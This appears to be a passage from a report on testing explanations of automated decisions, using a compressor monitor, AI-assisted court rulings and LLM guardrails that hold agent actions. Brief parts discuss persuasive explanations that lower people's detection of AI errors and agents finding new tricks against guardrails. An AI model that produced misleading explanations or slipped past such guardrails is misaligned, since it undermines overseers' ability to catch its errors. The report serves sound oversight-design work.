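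Error rates also differ. The simulated or selected AI systems in the volunteer experiments were wrong in 16% to 40% of cases, so participants encountered several errors within minutes. An operator may go a long time without encountering a wrong stop, and so get little practice in recognising one.

### More trust, fewer appeals

An affected person who accepts a wrong decision does not contest it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release on research from two Dublin universities, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. An explanation raised their confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

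The researchers see this as a way to make court decisions seem more legitimate. The explanations would be beneficial if they mainly discouraged hopeless appeals. But the participants had no real case, so the study can't show whether people with good grounds for appeal would give up just as often.

### How well the verification account holds up

The maze studies are the best evidence for the account because the researchers decided how much effort checking would take before they observed what people did. For most other experiments, readers have to judge the effort after seeing the result, which makes it tempting to call an explanation easy to check because it worked.

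The account doesn't fit some findings well. It predicts that people will ignore an explanation that takes too much effort to check and behave as they would without it, but Bansal and colleagues observed that people accepted more wrong answers when they were given explanations. People seem to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which the account has to include as a separate effect.

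In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from overlooking an ingredient, and the explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. People could easily compare the list with the photograph, but those with the ordinary displays still followed most of the wrong suggestions. They may not have known to make that comparison.

Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal's expert explanations for LSAT questions, and students did significantly better with the language model's explanations than with the experts'. The experts' arguments were at most two sentences long, so they may have given students fewer steps to check, but nobody has tested that.

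The mazes are also an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The compressor's explanation, "mainly vibration", looks the same whether the sensor is sound or loose. Software can find a flaw as obvious as a path through a wall without a person, so the operator's remaining task is to compare the explanation with information the system doesn't have, such as this morning's maintenance work.

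### When time is short

Under time pressure, each check takes up a larger share of the time available, so the account predicts that people will accept or reject by habit. A long explanation can make this worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive texts made response times longer and more variable without making decisions more accurate. A forced wait of 30 seconds is also unworkable when a pilot has only five seconds to respond.

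If the operator has no time to check an automated decision, an explanation can only make them more or less likely to accept it. The designer should then choose a default by comparing the harm of accepting a wrong decision with the harm of rejecting a correct one, and teach that default in training. For the compressor, the default is to leave the machine off.

If the operator has time for only one check, the display should make that check as short as possible. It could read "Vibration sensors disagree: 6.0 and 4.5 mm/s. At 4.5, the monitor would not have stopped the machine," instead of explaining why vibration counts. The software has already compared the readings, so the operator only has to find out which sensor is right. When a guardrail holds an AI agent's action, the equivalent is a button that opens the file the guardrail classified as internal, next to the button that approves the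 link.

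## How can an explanation be tested before operators rely on it?

An operator who has time for only one check should check the machine, so engineers have to check the explanation beforehand. EASA's objective on validity doesn't specify how. Engineers need the readings and the decision from each past stop so that they can rerun the system. EASA's guidance calls for such recordings, in enough detail to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs.

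### Changing the named input

Suppose the display gives the reason "mainly vibration, compared with a new machine at 3 mm/s and 60 °C". Engineers can test it in three steps:

1. Set the vibration to 3 mm/s, leave the temperature at 75 °C and rerun the monitor. The risk falls from 23% to 2.7%.
2. Put the vibration back to 6 mm/s, set the temperature to 60 °C and rerun. The risk falls to 8.3%.
3. Pass the reason if changing the named input lowers the risk more than changing any other input. Here it does.

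When the comparison values are this machine's monthly averages of 5 mm/s and 60 °C, the two risks are 12% and 8.3%, so the explanation "mainly vibration" fails the test. If the display gives no comparison case, engineers can't run the test because they don't know which value to try.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that the results of such tests depend on how researchers alter the inputs, and that different versions of a test can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Using the comparison case on the display at least determines which value to try.

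The test can also reject a true reason when either of two causes would be enough to stop the machine. In the simpler protection system at 8 mm/s and 95 °C, for example, resetting the vibration doesn't lift the stop because the temperature alone still triggers it. Engineers should therefore also start from the comparison case and raise only the named input. At 8 mm/s and 60 °C the system stops the machine, so vibration is a true reason.

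A guardrail built on a language model may give different verdicts on identical runs, so engineers need to test each change repeatedly. If the stated reason for a hold is an internal file, they can replace it with a public file and rerun the case 20 times. They can then restore the original file, change something the reason doesn't mention, such as the folder's name, and rerun the case another 20 times. If the hold disappears in 17 runs after the first change and in 2 after the second, the file affects the verdict. If the counts are 5 and 4, the stated reason fails the test.

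### Comparing predicted risks with failures

To test the risk estimate, engineers group past occasions by predicted risk and count the failures in each group. Suppose the monitor gave a risk of about 8% on 200 occasions and let the machine run. If that estimate is accurate, the machine should have failed within a day on about 16 of them. The count would fall between 9 and 24 about 95% of the time, so a count in that range passes. A count of 30 would mean the monitor's estimates are too low. The 200 occasions should come from many bearings, because hourly readings from one worn bearing are nearly the same case repeated.

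The monitor stops the machine when the predicted risk exceeds 10%, so the plant can't check predictions above that limit by counting failures in operation. It could instead use records from before it installed the monitor, or run removed bearings on a test rig. If a predicted risk of 23% is accurate and the rig strains the bearings as the compressor would, roughly 15 to 31 of 100 bearings with that prediction should fail.

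This tests the average risk in a group, but nobody observes the true risk of a single case. A bearing fails or survives, and either result is compatible with a risk of 10% or 45%. Suppose half of those 100 bearings had a true risk of 6% and half had 40%. About 23 would fail, so the group would pass. Yet the interval of 10% to 45% would be wrong for the bearings with a 6% risk, and for them the stop would have been a mistake.

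Splitting the group can reveal this. If the low-risk bearings all had a new lubricant, about 3 of those 50 would fail, compared with 20 of the others. But the plant can only make this split if it recorded which lubricant each bearing had.

Engineers can test the interval's arithmetic with artificial data. They draw the formula's weights from the prior and generate bearing records from those weights. They then compute a 95% interval for the risk at some reading and check whether it contains the risk those weights give. If they do this 200 times, about 190 of the intervals should contain the correct risk. This test can catch a software error or a poor approximation, but it can't show that real bearings follow the formula.

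### Rerunning the counterfactual

The first test of the explanation that the machine "would have kept running at 4.7 mm/s" is to enter 4.7 mm/s and 75 °C into the monitor. The risk is 9.6%, so the monitor lets the machine run and the counterfactual passes. A language model needs to be rerun in a new conversation, as Mayne and colleagues did.

The test also has to use the real system. When Ghazal and colleagues replayed their counterfactuals in the full simulator, only 46% to 91% remained valid on average, depending on the method.

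The second test varies the other inputs within their normal range. Suppose the bearing's temperature normally lies between 70 and 80 °C, with every value equally likely. The counterfactual holds only up to 75.5 °C, or about 55% of the time. A display can pass by including that temperature limit, as an explanation card does, or by giving 4.2 mm/s instead, which holds up to 80 °C.

Ghazal and colleagues ran a similar test, drawing 50 sets of random values for the inputs that a counterfactual had not changed. On average, 88% to 99% of these variants still passed. They also undid the changes to one input signal at a time to see whether the failure returned. The method with the most successful replays did poorly on this second test. Every change was necessary in only 55% of its valid counterfactuals, and an engineer who followed one of the other 45% would have made at least one unnecessary change.

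For the third test, engineers retrain the model on resampled records and try the counterfactual on each new version. If the log-odds at 4.7 mm/s have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 53 of 100 retrained monitors would let the machine run. A nearest counterfactual will usually do badly on this test because it lies right at the limit. It can still be true of the current monitor, but it is unsuitable as a lasting restart rule. For that, a plant could require agreement from, for example, 95 of 100 versions, which would lower the figure to about 3.7 mm/s.

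### How many checks are enough?

If 59 randomly sampled counterfactuals all pass, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such counterfactuals fail. If 5% did fail, each one would have a 0.95 chance of passing, and the chance of 59 passes in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

Ruling out a lower failure rate takes many more checks:

| Failure rate to rule out | Checks needed, all passing |
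|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An explanation that fails any of the 59 checks hasn't passed, and engineers can't simply replace the failed case with another. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 checks, and engineers have to choose it before they start. The test can also reject good explanations, since one that fails only 1% of the time has just a 55% chance of passing all 59 checks.

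The sample has to come from the kinds of stops operators will face. Fifty-nine stops from one hot week mostly test the explanation in hot weather. A plant with two stops a year would need almost 30 years to collect 59, so its engineers will probably use simulated readings, and the 5% figure then applies only to simulated stops. The same arithmetic works for stated reasons but not for risk intervals, because a single real case can't show whether its interval was right.

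### Can operators predict the system?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still confuse its readers. Researchers test understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict the system's decision from the input and the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see one decision explained and then predict what the system would do with an altered input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" for a harder task, in which people have to find a change that would reverse the decision.

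Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test how much an explanation's accuracy matters. Their 200 participants, all with degrees, saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A peak at one hidden place in the curve meant class A, and a valley there meant class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size surrounded that place, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band that marked it. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

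For some groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it only partly covered the right place:

| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% right was almost useless. The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. Even with a perfect explanation, many participants stayed near 50% while others did very well. Participants' ratings of the explanation matched their performance only when the band was fully correct, so asking operators whether they understand can't replace the test.

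Operators know their machine, so they would probably do better than strangers shown unlabelled curves. But the plant should look at each operator's score, because a group can average 69% even if several people in it are guessing. With 20 cases, half of them stops, someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable minimum.

The plant also needs to know what the explanation adds. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a procedure in which people predict a model's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanation. For the compressor, the new cases should include some that a careless reader would get wrong. For example, at 4.7 mm/s and 78 °C, the risk is 12% and the monitor stops the machine.

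### Can operators spot planted errors?

An explanation can help operators predict a monitor's decisions but make them worse at catching its mistakes, so testing prediction alone is not enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested both abilities with models that priced apartments. The test cases included a $649,000 apartment that one model priced at $1.19 million and another at $1.10 million. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its prices better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

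In a seeded-error trial, researchers mix known wrong decisions with right ones. For the compressor, the plant could use a simulator:

1. Prepare right stops and wrong ones. Each wrong stop has a cause the operator could discover, such as a second sensor that disagrees or a fitter's note.
2. Try the cases on a few operators without the explanation, and replace any wrong stop that everybody already catches.
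3. Divide the other operators at random into a group with the explanation and a group without it.
4. Count how many wrong stops and how many right stops each group overrides.

The second step follows advice in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment. On the review tasks, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people didn't already have, with one exception. A pilot without explanations could have revealed this before the main experiment.

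The pass criterion should be based on the cost of each kind of operator error. With the figures used earlier, overriding a right stop costs 13,000 on average, and accepting a wrong one costs 1,700. To pass, the explanation must therefore help operators catch at least eight more wrong stops for each additional right stop they override, after adjusting for how common right and wrong stops are at the plant.

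Operators' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for these counts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated how well explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations that researchers had generated separately from that process. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

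The trial should also record whether operators open the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found afterwards that they hadn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment said they used the explanations more when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

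Small trials may be inconclusive. Cohen and colleagues tested whether explanations helped more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, using data from 206 puzzle attempts by 27 students. They found no evidence of a difference, but their confidence interval included large differences in either direction. A plant with a dozen operators will have the same problem and may need to run the trial jointly with other plants.

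Planted errors can also look artificial. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an alternative used in a pilot with 42 people. The researchers trained a bike-rental model on limited data so that it made systematic errors, which users could learn to correct. For the compressor, engineers could fit a version of the formula to winter records only and test operators on summer stops.

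### The compressor message

A first version of the message might read:

"Compressor stopped. Failure risk 23%. Main cause: vibration. Would have kept running at 4.7 mm/s."

The message fails even though every number in it is correct. It includes a "main cause" but no comparison case, so engineers can't test that claim. Its counterfactual is only a single point, and it no longer holds at 76 °C. The message also lacks a warning about a loose or moved sensor.

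A corrected version is still short enough for a control room:

"The compressor was stopped to prevent a bearing failure. Of 100 occasions with these readings, about 23 would end in a failure within 24 hours; the limit is 10. Vibration is 6 mm/s, up from 4 mm/s this morning. Temperature is unchanged at 75 °C. The compressor would have kept running with vibration up to 4.7 mm/s and temperature up to 75 °C. A lower reading alone does not make the bearing safer, so both the sensor and the bearing need checking before a restart. Oil pressure and maintenance were not considered."

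Engineers can test two parts of this explanation, the comparison with this morning and the counterfactual, with the formula alone. Returning the vibration to this morning's 4 mm/s lowers the risk to 5.7% and lifts the stop, and the temperature can't explain the difference because it hasn't changed. The counterfactual needs only one rerun, at 4.7 mm/s and 75 °C, because the calculated risk rises with both readings, so lowering either one can only reduce it. A monitor whose calculated risk didn't always rise with the readings would need the random checks.

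The interval stays hidden until the operator presses a button, which can also show the monitor's version and the limit of 4.2 mm/s at 80 °C. Testing the figure of 23 would require bearing records, and testing whether the warning works would require a trial with operators.

### Conditions nobody sampled

None of these tests can show what happens in conditions the sample didn't include. If 2% of stops involve a new lubricant that makes the explanation wrong every time, a random sample of 59 stops has about a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of including no stops with that lubricant. The explanation could then pass with a perfect score and still be wrong whenever the new lubricant is in use. If the plant introduces the lubricant after the test, the sample can't include it.

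Engineers can calculate what the compressor's formula will do at any reading, even one that has never occurred, but not whether a bearing at 110 °C will behave as the formula predicts. They don't even know in advance what a language-model guardrail will do with an unfamiliar kind of file or a new trick by an agent.

EASA's check for untested conditions covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because 8 mm/s and 45 °C might each fall within the tested range without having been tested together. Such a monitor can warn the operator that the tests no longer apply, but only if its inputs reveal the new conditions. A change in the lubricant might not show up, because the compressor has no sensor for it.

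Trials with people have the same limit, because operators who know they are in a trial expect errors and look for them. The results don't show what those operators will do on a night shift two years later, after a long run of correct stops.
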